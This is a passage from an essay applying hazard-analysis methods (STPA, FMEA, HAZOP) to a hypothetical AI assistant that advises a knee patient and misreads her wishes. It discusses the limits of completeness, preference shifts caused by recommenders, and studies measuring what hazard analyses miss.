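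An analyst could therefore put the woman above the assistant and treat its recommendation as feedback to her. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change the results much, because analysts who miss a problem among the control actions find it when they examine the feedback. For the knee assistant, drawing the loop both ways is worthwhile because the second drawing gives the woman a process model of her own. In that model, the analyst can find her false belief that the assistant would have mentioned kneeling if surgery affected it.

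### Four ways to go wrong with one recommendation

An unsafe control action is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, which the table applies to the action "recommend surgery". The assumed facts about the woman differ from row to row because the analyst is looking for any circumstances in which the assistant's behaviour would be a mistake.

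| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The assistant does not recommend surgery when other treatments have failed and she would choose the operation if informed | H1 |
| Given when harmful | It recommends surgery when she would refuse if she knew how doubtful kneeling is | H1 |
| Too early or out of order | It recommends surgery before telling her that she may be unable to kneel afterwards | H2 |
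| Too late | It recommends surgery only after a year of exercises that did not help | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | It drops surgery from its advice after she says "maybe later" | H1 |
| Continued too long | It goes on recommending surgery after she has declined with full knowledge of the facts | H1 |

The assistant can also take the right action to the wrong degree. If surgery scores only slightly higher than injections, strongly recommending surgery is excessive.

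Only an action with a duration can stop too soon or continue too long. This assistant shows its top option whenever the user opens it, so its recommendation lasts until something changes it. If the designers made it send single messages instead, the analyst would treat "withdraw the recommendation" as a separate action, which could come too early or too late.

Leveson and Thomas require the context to describe what is true, not what the controller believes. "Recommends surgery when it wrongly assumes that kneeling doesn't matter" is a poor entry because it mixes the action with one possible cause. This rule is harder to follow for wishes than for machines, because instruments can confirm that an aircraft is taking off, but whether "she would refuse if informed" is true depends on the analyst's reference standard. The team therefore needs to choose a standard before it fills in the table.

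The team also can't delete a row just because a safeguard exists. The surgeon may well ask the woman about kneeling, but STPA is a worst-case analysis, so the team has to assume the surgeon doesn't ask.

Each row can become a constraint on the assistant, but some constraints are much easier to check than others. A transcript shows whether the assistant mentioned kneeling before it recommended surgery. A program could enforce that order, much as Doshi and colleagues' rules would make the calendar agent send emails after a change. It is harder to check that she would still want surgery if she were informed, because no transcript can show this.

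### A refusal for lack of money

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from an unsafe control action to explain it. Suppose the woman refused surgery two years ago because she couldn't afford several weeks off work. She now has a job with paid sick leave and would choose surgery. Her record contains only her refusal, so the assistant concludes that she dislikes surgery and recommends exercise.

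Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a process model may not match reality. The analyst can check each one against the refusal.

| Possible flaw | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|
| The feedback is incorrect | No. She did refuse |
| The feedback is correct, but the controller misinterprets or ignores it | Yes. The assistant treats a lack of money as a dislike of surgery |
| The feedback arrives late or never | Yes. The assistant never learns about her new job |
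| The design does not provide the feedback | Yes. The record has no field for reasons, and the assistant does not ask |

They illustrate misinterpretation with an aircraft's automatic brakes. After landing, the brake controller may register a wheel speed of zero, treat the aircraft as stopped, and not brake. But the wheels can appear to stop for a moment while the system is preventing a skid, even though the aircraft is still moving. The woman's refusal is misleading in a similar way, because it depended on her finances as well as her wishes, and the user model has no entry for her finances.

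The assistant should ask the patient why she refused and whether anything has changed since. The second question is necessary because she might say she couldn't take time off work and not think to mention her new job. Simply giving all old refusals less weight would not work, since some patients refused out of fear and are still afraid.

The FMEA worksheet has one row for the missing reason and another for treating the refusal as lasting. STPA connects them in a single chain, from the missing field in the record to years of avoidable pain, and adds the information that never arrives. For this scenario, STPA is a modest improvement over FMEA.

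Analysts also have to explain how good advice could go wrong after the assistant gives it. For example, the assistant might recommend injections first, with surgery in reserve, but the woman's phone might cut the message off after "injections". Or her daughter might read the message aloud and leave out the part she disagrees with. The user model is correct in both cases, so asking the woman more about her wishes would not help.

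### When nobody names the value

Every entry in an STPA traces back to a loss, so a value that the team doesn't name in the first step will probably be missing from the later steps too. If the team left prayer out of its list of values, the analysis would not identify a recommendation as unsafe when the assistant made it before anyone mentioned kneeling.

Thomas and colleagues' study of clinical decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows how the losses listed in STPA's first step limit the rest of the analysis. They list six: harm to patients, staff burnout, damage to reputation, fewer patients treated, weaker ties with other institutions, and unaffordable costs. None is about a patient receiving a treatment she would not have chosen. Their control structure includes the patient, but because of limited time they analysed only a part of it that leaves her out.

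The unsafe actions they list for clinicians who treat patients include giving a treatment that doesn't match the patient's condition, interacts badly with another condition, or comes too late to work. Again, none concerns a treatment the patient would refuse if informed. The omission is understandable, since the study was meant to find weaknesses in the department's software and in how staff manage it. But a team that copied the study's list of losses for the knee assistant would also copy the omission.

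The study did find feedback problems like the knee assistant's. Three or four people manage about 4,000 alert rules, and they learn that a rule is broken mainly when a clinician chooses to report it. The department documents why it approved each rule, but no formal mechanism connects that reason to the rule once it is in use. Similarly, the woman's record contains her refusal but not her reason for it.

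Clinicians override about 90% of alerts, according to the department's data. But the figure includes notices that offer only an "OK" button, so it doesn't show how many alerts clinicians disagreed with. An assistant that treated a tap on "OK" as agreement would make the opposite mistake and overestimate how often users agree.

Thomas and colleagues drew on staff interviews and the structure of the system. They recommend making someone formally responsible for the rules and for monitoring their effects. Their report does not test whether these changes would reduce errors.

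*From Silos to Systems* suggests looking for losses more widely. Its STPA guideline, PHASE, is for people without training in system safety. It defines a loss as a case in which a stakeholder's value is disregarded or violated. Analysts look for losses in published lists of harms, industry regulations, and research with the people affected.

The guideline came from three case studies, which used different sources and found different kinds of losses.

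| System | Main sources | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warnings for premature babies | A published paper and a meeting with the developer and data scientist | Death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation, loss of privacy |
| Automatic insulin doses | Monthly meetings with two researchers | Death or injury, loss of comfort and autonomy |
| Image generation for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, including artists | Loss of creativity, diversity and accessibility |

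The analysis of the artists' tools listed the widest range of losses beyond physical harm, while the sepsis analysis listed nothing about what parents want for their child. This fits the idea that consulting users brings out more of their values. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the systems are very different and the insulin analysis included comfort and autonomy after meetings with researchers. Only four graduate students tested an early draft of the guideline, so their results are limited evidence of how well newcomers can use it.

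Even a good workshop could miss kneeling. Suppose one knee patient in ten has an important reason to kneel. A workshop of 15 randomly chosen patients would have a 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, chance of including none of them. If one did attend, she might not think to mention kneeling, just as the woman in the example didn't.

### Stating the loss more broadly

The team could try to avoid this problem by adding a broader loss, such as "advice contrary to what the person cares about", which covers kneeling even if nobody has thought of it. A broader loss also makes it easier to add or revise hazards later, which Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider when they find an important unsafe action that leads to none of their hazards. But someone still has to recognise the action as important, which is difficult for a team that doesn't know the woman kneels.

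The broad wording is also hard to use in the later steps. Leveson and Thomas warn against hazards such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight", because the wording doesn't specify what makes the flight unsafe. They say some analysts who wrote such hazards struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases. "The assistant recommends surgery when this is contrary to what she cares about" has the same fault, so a designer reading it would not know what to change.

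To make a hazard more specific, Leveson and Thomas suggest asking what someone needs to control to prevent it. If the hazard is an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground, the answer is its deceleration, acceleration and steering. The team could divide the broad loss by value, into kneeling, living independently and so on, but it would then have to name the values after all. Dividing it by what the assistant does is more promising. The woman might be choosing a treatment:

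- before the assistant has asked what she would hate to give up;
- on advice that depends on a default nobody has checked with her;
- without having seen what the assistant assumes about her.

Designers can act on all three without having thought of kneeling. For instance, they could stop the assistant from recommending an irreversible treatment if changing one of its defaults would change the advice. This rule could catch the kneeling error, because step 3 contains a default for kneeling, but it would miss a value that has no entry. An open question might reveal such a value, but only if the woman realises it is relevant.

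A broad loss is enough for the calendar agent. Doshi and colleagues don't need to know which appointments would embarrass a user, because their rule keeps every event private from people who aren't attending, and the calendar already lists the attendees. The knee assistant has no such list of what a patient would hate to lose. The broad loss is still worth including because it leads the team to check whether the assistant asks about her values, but it doesn't provide the right question to ask.

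### Advice that changes its own evidence

Another hazard is that the assistant's advice affects the behaviour it later uses as evidence. Drawing the assistant and the woman as a loop makes this easier to see. Suppose the assistant recommends exercise because she once refused surgery. She tries exercise on that advice, and the assistant records this as a second choice against surgery.

An assistant can quickly become overconfident about a patient's wishes if its designers wrongly assumed how patients respond to advice. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that she dislikes surgery. Its designers assumed that patients who dislike surgery accept advice to exercise 90% of the time, and other patients 60% of the time. Each time she accepts, the odds that she dislikes surgery increase by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. After five acceptances the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability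 of 88%. But if patients accept whatever the assistant recommends, regardless of how they feel about surgery, her five acceptances contain no information about her wishes, and the probability should still be 50%.

The designers could reduce this error by storing the assistant's recommendation next to each choice, then giving little weight to choices that follow the advice and much more to those that go against it.

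Researchers studied this loop in recommender systems before conversational assistants became common. In *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, Liu and Dean (2022) treat the recommender as the controller and the user as the controlled process, though they say they do not endorse "mind control". A controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, actions that affect the process, a model of the process, and feedback.

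A car's autopilot meets these conditions fairly easily. Its designers can define a destination and traffic rules, use physics to describe how the car moves, and add sensors where they need them. A recommender also has a clear objective, such as getting clicks, but it is hard to specify what the system must avoid. One constraint might be that its recommendations should not make the user more depressed, but clicks don't measure depression. Liu and Dean also ask what a good model of the user should contain, such as whether a system that recommends articles needs to know only what she wants at the moment or also her mood and long-term goals. An analyst of the knee assistant has to answer a similar question when choosing a reference standard.

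Liu and Dean trace three failures from news coverage to different parts of the loop.

| Failure | What went wrong in the loop |
|---|---|
| Facebook gave priority to posts with long comments, and its feed became more toxic | The model did not anticipate how people would react to the change |
| YouTube Kids showed children disturbing videos | The company relied on feedback from children who might not recognise or report a problem |
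| Facebook showed job and housing ads unequally by race and gender | The goal of reaching likely clickers conflicted with anti-discrimination law |

The YouTube case is most like the knee assistant, since the woman can't report that the advice ignores kneeling if she doesn't know surgery affects it. But Liu and Dean started from failures that were already public, so their analysis, which they call preliminary, shows that the loop helps explain such failures, not that it would have predicted them.

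In the same year, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure the loop's effect on what people want. They argue that a recommender trained to do well over a long period has an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They say designers should estimate these changes before releasing a system, using past data on user behaviour, and judge whether they are acceptable. Designers can also penalise the system during training for moving users outside a range of "safe shifts", which might be based on how users' preferences would change without the system's interference.

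Carroll and colleagues' simulations show why the choice of standard matters. In one comparison, they scored the same two recommenders by three sets of preferences, with higher scores better.

| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after the system influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have developed naturally | −1.09 | 4.57 |

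An analyst who looked only at what users wanted afterwards would choose the system without the penalty, even though it gave users almost nothing of value by their original preferences. The penalised system's high scores in the lower two rows are less surprising, because its training rewarded it for staying close to such preferences. Its score in the top row fell by only about 30%, which is the more useful finding.

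These users were simulated, and natural change isn't always the right standard for real ones. A penalty based on it might discourage the assistant from telling the woman about kneeling pads, because knowing about them could make her more willing to have surgery.

Language models have since extended this loop to conversation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes it on a large scale, where models repeatedly learn from people's preferences while their output influences those preferences. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that closes the loop within a single conversation. It retrieves notes about the user's preferences, adds the most relevant to its prompt and writes a response. It then uses the user's next message to score the response, and the score adjusts which notes it retrieves in future. If the knee assistant worked this way, a polite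 "thanks, I'll try that" could make it more likely to retrieve the notes behind its advice to exercise.

Simulations can test part of this before real users are involved. *EchoTrace* (2026) replaces a chosen share of users' later activity with items that a language model recommended and keeps the rest. This can show how recommendations distort the data a system learns from, but not whether people would come to want what the system recommended, because the simulation changes only their records. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), which covers newer simulators built on language models, warns that simulated feedback may not match real behaviour, especially when recommendations influence later preferences.

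An analyst also has to know where the assistant stores what it learns. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes adapting within a conversation, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model itself. Deleting the old refusal from the assistant's memory could correct its advice to this woman. But if the developers have trained the model on data from thousands of patients who accepted exercise because the assistant recommended it, the same bias could affect the next patient, who has never refused anything.

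Slow influence is still difficult to fit into an STPA. *From Silos to Systems* acknowledges that control actions and feedback do not capture shared decisions or social influence well. If the woman and the assistant work out what she wants over twenty conversations, an analyst may find no single message to call unsafe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* proposes questions about the whole series instead, such as whether the advice broadens or narrows her options and whether her feedback corrects the assistant's assumptions or amplifies them. A team could begin by checking how often the knee assistant listed surgery as an option over a year and, if it stopped, whether that was because of something she said or because she kept accepting exercise.

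## What it would mean for a list of misreadings to be complete

All three analyses of the knee assistant include kneeling because we learn at the start of the story that the woman kneels to pray. A real team would not be told this. It could still finish its worksheet and call the list complete, but "complete" could mean four different things, and whether the claim was true would depend on which one the team meant.

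| Claim about | What the team says | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | We considered every prompt that the method produced | Look for blank cells in the worksheet |
| The model | We found every hazard in our model of the system | Search the model, by hand or with software |
| Incidents | We covered every misreading known to have happened | Compare the list with complaints and published cases |
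| Misreadings | We listed every misreading that could occur | No direct check exists |

Engineers already use the word "complete" in several ways. Some years ago Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operating companies about how they carried out HAZOP. Some companies recorded only the items that called for action. Others also recorded hazards that the design already dealt with, and others made an entry for every guide word, even when it led to no hazard. Each kind of record is complete in some sense, but only the last lets an outsider check a claim that the team considered every prompt. Rushton and colleagues add that how much a team records has no simple relation to how effective its study is.

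### A finished worksheet without kneeling

Suppose the designers of the knee assistant have never thought about kneeling, so the user model has only two entries, a wish for less pain and a dislike of surgery. The HAZOP team applies nine guide words to six attributes of each entry and fills in all 108 cells, so its claim to have considered every prompt is true.

The team then searches its model for every way in which either entry could mislead the assistant. Software can sometimes make such a search exhaustive within limits, as it did for the calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues modelled. If the search misses nothing, the claim about the model is also true. The claim about incidents is true too if the developer has received 40 complaints and every one matches a row. Those 40 don't include complaints from patients who could no longer kneel after surgery, because these patients blamed the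 surgeon or their own knee rather than the assistant.

The woman still prays on her knees, but no row covers this. The first three claims in the table are true, but the claim about misreadings is false.

Past incidents are a weak guide to rare failures, even in industry. Rushton and colleagues write that a safety trip, a device that shuts equipment down in an emergency, has to be so reliable that an unacceptable one could go unnoticed through fifteen or so years of satisfactory operation. They are answering the view that a company need not study an installation that has run well for years. The knee team can infer even less from a lack of complaints.

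The claim about misreadings covers only those that could change the advice, so the woman's taste in music doesn't count. But the team often can't tell whether a wish counts until somebody has thought about it. Her wish to keep her dog, for example, would count if she lived alone and couldn't walk it for weeks after an operation.

### The argument for completeness

A defender of HAZOP could argue that the method is able to list every misreading:

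1. Every misreading is a deviation in some attribute of an inferred preference.
2. The list of attributes is complete.
3. The guide words exhaust the ways in which an attribute can deviate.
4. The team recognises every instance that matters.

If the first three premises are true, every misreading belongs in some cell of the table. If the fourth is also true, the team writes down every one that matters.

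Some practitioners come close to accepting the middle two. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says that a standard guide word and a process parameter can generate "any conceivable deviation from design intent". Rushton and colleagues say more cautiously that HAZOP is highly complete in the deviations it considers, and that this "potentially" makes it highly complete in the hazards it finds.

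**Every misreading is a deviation.** This premise fails when the assistant has inferred nothing about something the woman wants. A team can always ask about NO flow in a pipe, because the pipe is on the drawing whether or not anything flows through it. If the assistant has inferred nothing about kneeling, there is no entry to ask about. The team could apply NO to her wish to kneel if it started from what she wants instead of what the assistant has inferred, but it would need a list of her wishes, which it doesn't have.

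The assistant can also understand each preference correctly but misjudge how they combine. Suppose the woman would accept an operation, and would accept her sister moving in to help, but not both in the same year. A user model that records both preferences correctly could still lead to bad advice. An analyst can treat "combination with other wishes" as one more attribute, which preserves the premise by making the list of attributes longer.

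**The list of attributes is complete.** The HAZOP table already needed "reason" as a seventh attribute. "Combination" would be an eighth, and nothing proves that there isn't a ninth. Primatech warns that there is no universal standard for what a statement of design intent should include, and that teams who pick their parameters from a checklist probably miss scenarios as a result.

This premise is more plausible than it may look. Attributes describe the form of a preference, and a wish to kneel in prayer has the same form as a wish to keep playing golf. Both have a strength, a scope, a holder and so on. A team could try its attributes on a hundred very different preferences, and if it found no new attributes in the last fifty, it would have fair reason to think its list was nearly complete.

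A short list of attributes can still allow many misreadings. An assistant can misread the strength of a preference only as too high or too low, so MORE and LESS cover every error in strength. They don't cover every error in content, because actions such as kneeling to pray and walking to the shops don't fall on a single scale.

**The guide words are exhaustive.** For content, a team can derive the guide words from their definitions. All, some or none of the intention holds, and something else may or may not be present.

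| How much of the intention holds | Anything else present? | Guide word |
|---|---|---|
| All | No | None needed, since the entry is correct |
| All | Yes | AS WELL AS |
| Some | No | PART OF |
| Some | Yes | PART OF together with AS WELL AS |
| None | No | NO |
| None | Yes | OTHER THAN, or REVERSE if it is the opposite |

The premise is true of content. The six rows cover every case because OTHER THAN includes whatever the other five leave out, but the team learns nothing from that prompt about what the remaining cases might be.

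Suppose the user model records that the woman would most hate to lose her daily walk, when in fact she would most hate to lose praying on her knees. The deviation is "content: OTHER THAN", so the team asks what a patient might hate to lose other than walking. One person suggests driving and another suggests gardening. They write both down and move to the next cell. The prompt covered kneeling to pray in the sense that it was one of the correct answers, but the prompt didn't lead anyone to think of it.

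An experiment on a similar catch-all suggests that people notice very little of what it contains. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Some people saw a version that left out three of the named causes, so those causes belonged under "other". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

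*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for one of the shortened diagrams. College students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of delays under "other". Among those who saw the shortened one, that share should have risen to 46.8% to cover the omitted causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to what was missing. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

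The evidence applies only indirectly to OTHER THAN, because the participants estimated the size of a category and did not have to name its contents. The 46.8% figure also comes from other students' estimates, not from breakdown records. But if people who can see a branch marked "other" treat it as nearly empty, a team with a full worksheet may well do the same.

**The team recognises every instance.** This premise requires the team to notice whatever the guide words don't name. Rushton and colleagues write that some guide words have a "catch-all quality" that is hard to cover fully, and that a team can examine a deviation and still miss one of its causes or consequences. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018), a short note on process hazard analysis, also cites limits on how creatively people think in meetings, incompetent team members and a shortage of resources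 as obstacles to completeness.

HAZOP gives a team several chances to find the same hazard. Rushton and colleagues count this as a strength, although the repetition is tedious and can make people lose interest. Suppose five cells each give the team a 20% chance of thinking of kneeling. If the chances were independent, the probability of thinking of it at least once would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because if nobody in the room has any reason to kneel, the team will probably miss it in all five cells.

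A team can also fail to recognise that kneeling matters after someone has mentioned it. A physiotherapist might bring it up, and a colleague might answer, correctly, that most knee patients call it unimportant. The team then drops kneeling from the list, although it was the one row this patient needed.

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* that methods such as HAZOP and FMEA "do not guarantee completeness" and that only a system approach can provide it. For misread values, a system approach such as STPA would mainly strengthen the claim about the model, because someone must still name the value first.

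### Why preferences are open-ended

The difficulty with recognition will persist because preferences are open-ended, so a team can never finish listing everything that people care about.

One patient kneels to pray, another to lay carpets and another to play with a grandchild. Patients with the same reason can also want different things. One carpet layer may want to work for two more years until he retires, and another only until his son can take over the business. Any activity can combine with any purpose, person or condition to make a new wish, and some of these wishes would change the advice.

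The woman's wishes can also depend on context. She might be willing to pray on a chair at home but not at a family funeral. An assistant that learned of her wish at home and applied it everywhere would be wrong about the funeral, which matters most to her.

She may also have no preference until somebody asks, because she has never needed to compare kneeling with a chair. When the surgeon raises it, she works out an answer on the spot, and she might have worked out a different one after a bad night's sleep. Before that conversation, she had no settled wish for the assistant to get right or wrong.

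Even a perfect list for this woman would have limited use for the next patient, because two people can both type that they want to "stay active" when one means hiking and the other means living without a carer.

A chemical plant is also hard to analyse completely, even though its main parameters, such as flow, temperature, pressure and composition, are few and physical, and instruments can measure them. Primatech describes the design intent of most processes as complex and partly subtle, and a single cell can hold several deviations. AS WELL AS flow, for instance, might mean that the liquid reacts in the pipe or that it foams, and the team has no rule for deciding when it has thought of everything else that could happen there. Context matters in plants too. Rushton and colleagues point out that start-up, shut-down and maintenance are likely to be more hazardous than normal running, and that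 companies differ in whether they examine these phases separately.

The remaining difference is mostly in the reference standard. A plant has one set of designers, who chose what it should do and can be asked about it, while the assistant meets a new person every time. Measuring a reactor's temperature also barely changes it, but asking the woman about chairs can give her a preference she didn't have before.

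The other half of the contrast is overstated too, because the assistant advises on only three treatments, and each affects a patient's life in a limited number of ways. The team could list what each treatment might take away instead of listing patients' wishes. A surgeon would soon name kneeling, along with weeks off work and the risks of an anaesthetic, so the list would have a row for kneeling even if the team didn't know that some patients kneel to pray. This list would be shorter than a list of wishes but still incomplete, because a detail that looks trivial to a surgeon, such as the month of the operation or an ingredient in an injection, may decide the matter for a particular patient.

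### Improbable and unconceived possibilities

Economists who study unawareness distinguish a possibility that someone considers and dismisses from one that never occurs to them. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) uses the example of Columbus. He presumably considered reaching India, turning back, losing ships and drowning, and could have called any of these unlikely, but he could not have assigned a probability to finding a new continent because he had not thought of that outcome.

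Their model builds a person's set of possibilities from the actions and outcomes the person knows about. An outcome with a probability of zero is still in the set, and new evidence can raise its probability. When the person discovers an outcome they had not thought of, the set grows to include it.

Karni and Vierø also describe an intermediate case. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and about the disease, but did not see that one could lead to the other. Similarly, the knee assistant's designers know that some people kneel to pray and that surgery affects the knee, but they may not have connected the two.

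An improbable misreading has a row on the worksheet, with an occurrence score of 1. The team may decide not to act on it, but the row stays in the record, and a single complaint about kneeling would be enough to reopen it. A misreading that nobody thought of has no row, so when the complaint arrives, somebody has to realise that it is a new kind of problem, and might easily file it under "unhappy with surgery" instead.

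A missing possibility also distorts the figures for those on the list. Suppose the team considers two reasons for the woman's old refusal, fear at 60% and money at 40%. Then someone suggests that she refused because of kneeling, and the team gives this 20%. Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, keeps the older possibilities in the same ratio, here 3 to 2, so fear falls to 48% and money to 32%. The original figures were too high because the team had assumed nothing was missing and made them add up to 100%.

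The rule doesn't fit some discoveries. If the team learns about kneeling because the woman says "hospitals never bothered me, I just can't give up kneeling", it should lower the probability of fear much more than the probability of money. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give counterexamples to the rule and accept that growing awareness can change a person's beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the theory so that a discovery can also rule out states that a person had thought possible.

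People can know that their list is probably incomplete without knowing what is missing. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, represent this with an extra outcome that means "none of the above". In their example, two medicines can each succeed or fail, which makes four combinations, or nine if each medicine might also have an unknown side effect. The knee assistant's three treatments would give 2³ = 8 combinations of success and failure, and 3³ = 27 with the extra outcome. The 27 combinations are exhaustive by definition, as the guide words are, but 19 of them include an outcome that nobody can yet describe.

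Even this extra outcome can miss the kneeling error. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways in which awareness grows. A tenant who has considered only whether the rent will rise may realise that the landlord could sell the flat, which adds a possibility incompatible with the others. She may also realise that interest rates could change, which splits the possibilities she already had. Kneeling is an example of the second kind. The team has listed "surgery relieves her pain" and "surgery does not relieve her pain", and one of these must be true. If she ends up free of pain but unable to kneel, the outcome matches the first item, so nobody has a reason to tick "none of the above". A list can therefore cover every case and still be too coarse to show the loss.

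The team can overlook a misreading that its members already know about. Steele and Stefánsson count people as unaware of a possibility if they could not take it into account in a decision without further evidence or reflection, even if they know it well in other settings. For example, someone carefully comparing careers might forget to consider health. This kind of unawareness is easier to fix, because a different colleague or a better question could bring the possibility to mind.

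Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a category for literally everything else makes sense, since a person would need some grasp of all possibilities to know what was left over. They accept a more modest category for whatever the person thinks she may have left out. A team could adopt this version by writing "we have probably missed something that this patient cares about" and taking it seriously. In Karni and Vierø's model, people attach a value to the unknown outcome, and those who fear it act more cautiously. That would give the knee team a reason to take extra care before recommending an irreversible operation.

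Finding a missing item doesn't always bring a team closer to the end of the list. Karni and Vierø note that each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer to explore, while the discovery of DNA's structure made people think they knew less than they had supposed. Adding kneeling to the list could have the second effect if it leads somebody to ask about patients who squat to cook or sit on the floor to eat. The team would then have a longer list but be less confident that it was complete.

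### When a list of categories is enough

A defender of HAZOP can concede all of this and still argue that it may be enough to list every category of misreading, provided that each category has a control that works for any misreading in it. Sprinklers, for example, work whether a fire starts in a toaster or a wastepaper basket, so the people who install them don't need a list of everything that could burn.

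This is the strongest reply, and it works for many cells of the knee assistant's table. If the assistant asks again before using an old entry, it can catch an outdated wish about kneeling, golf or living with a sister, even if the designers never thought of that wish.

| Category | Control | Does it work whatever the wish is? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, LATE | Ask whether an old entry still holds | Yes, if she answers with care |
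| Holder, OTHER THAN | Ask who is typing | Yes, if the answer is honest |
| Certainty, MORE | Confirm a passing remark before using it | Yes, if she has made up her mind |
| Strength, LESS | Ask her to rank the wish against pain relief | Only if she thinks that the two can be traded |
| Content, NO | Ask what she would hate to give up | Only if she realises that the wish is relevant |

The controls that work share three features. The assistant can tell when to use them without understanding the wish, because its records show an old date or an unconfirmed remark. The same response suits every wish in the category. And the person who knows the content of the wish supplies it, since the designers could not.

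A missing preference fails the first of these tests. An entry that doesn't exist has no date and no confidence level, so nothing in the records triggers a control. The assistant can ask every patient an open question, but this woman would probably not think to mention prayer.

The approach also fails when wishes in the same category need different responses. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) argues that people do not regard all unknowns alike. Someone may expect "something terrible" from one choice and "a minor inconvenience" from another. An outside observer can confirm that something unforeseen happened, but not how the person feels about it. An assistant that put every unlisted wish in one category would respond to the loss of prayer in the same way as to a dislike of hospital food.

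Suppose the designers, as a precaution, have the assistant refer a patient to a clinician whenever she mentions a wish it can't classify. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 mention such a wish, and for 10 of them it would change the advice. The control catches all 10 but also uses 290 appointments that other patients could have had. If the clinic has room for only 50, somebody has to look at the content of the wishes to decide which are serious.

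Finally, a control only helps if the misreading is assigned to the right category. Suppose the woman types "I get down on the floor every morning", and the assistant files this as an exercise habit. It has a good control for exercise habits, which is to confirm them with the patient, so it asks whether she exercises on the floor each morning. She does a few stretches before she prays, so she answers yes, and the misreading goes uncorrected.

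## How much hazard analyses miss, and how to estimate it

Engineers have worried for decades about gaps in their hazard lists, but few have tried to measure them. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* notes that people often criticise such analyses as incomplete, but that the methods have received little scientific evaluation. Measuring the gaps is difficult mainly because it requires a fuller list for comparison, and nobody has a list of everything that can go wrong in a real system. Researchers have instead compared analyses with the results of another method, the work of a second team, or records of accidents.

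### A distillation unit in Denmark

In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) applied several methods in turn to a small chemical plant that started up in November 1980 and separates methanol from another product. Risø National Laboratory collaborated with the plant's owner, Grindsted Products, and two risk analysts worked with the design engineer and the plant's safety officer. Using these methods, the team found about 200 significant hazards identifiable from the plant's diagrams.

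| Methods applied so far | Share of those hazards found |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% |
| HAZOP and action error analysis | 99.0% |
| The same, plus a hazard tree | 99.5% |
| The same, plus the safety officer's checks | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because Taylor and colleagues assumed that they had found every hazard by then.

In action error analysis, analysts take each step of the operating procedure and consider what happens if the operator does it too early, too late, for too long, on the wrong object and so on. It took about 45 person-hours of meetings, compared with about 25 person-hours for the HAZOP, including desk work. It found so much more largely because nobody had written the operating procedures when the team did the HAZOP. The team could ask what would happen if a valve failed, but it had little reason to think of a valve that an operator had left open in the previous step.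 The plant also worked in batches, so the normal state of a valve changed from step to step.

The 35% figure is therefore a poor guide to HAZOP in general. It is more relevant to the knee assistant, because the order of steps also matters in a conversation. A team that examined only the stored entry about kneeling could find every error in it and still miss that the assistant recommends surgery before asking the question.

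Start-up revealed about 20 more hazards that the diagrams could not have shown, which lowered the completeness of all the desk work to about 90%. For example, one drain released a jet of hot water that hit a neighbouring pipe and splashed the operator.

In the last days of testing, the team also discovered that a single fault in the controller could open the bottom valve and release boiling methanol. It had identified this problem months earlier, but the note was ambiguous and a partial fix made the problem look solved. A count of listed hazards would include this one, although the plant nearly went into service with it. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team that solves a safety problem should analyse its solution again.

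One small comparison within the project suggests that prompts help. The team first analysed a reactor design that the company never built, and recorded 9 possible disturbances in the distillation equipment. It later analysed the corresponding parts of the final plant with a checklist of typical causes, and recorded 19. The team had more practice by then, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase. Still, this is better evidence than the EHAZOP questionnaire, in which pupils guessed what they would have missed.

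Taylor and colleagues tested methods they had helped develop, on one plant, and wrote immediately after start-up. They called the report interim because only several years of operation would show how well the analysis had worked. They also distinguish two measures of completeness, the share of possible sources of risk that a team finds and the share of the expected loss that those sources account for. Their percentages measure the first, so a team could list 95% of the ways the knee assistant might misread patients and still miss the one that does the most harm. In an earlier report on the same work, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) argues that analysts should at least know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

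### Accident records as the reference

Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks. He had analysts study the same system independently, then compared their results with those of other methods and with actual accidents. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, a later British study by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, gives some of his figures. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope that the experiment identified, but only 71% of those in the accident reports.

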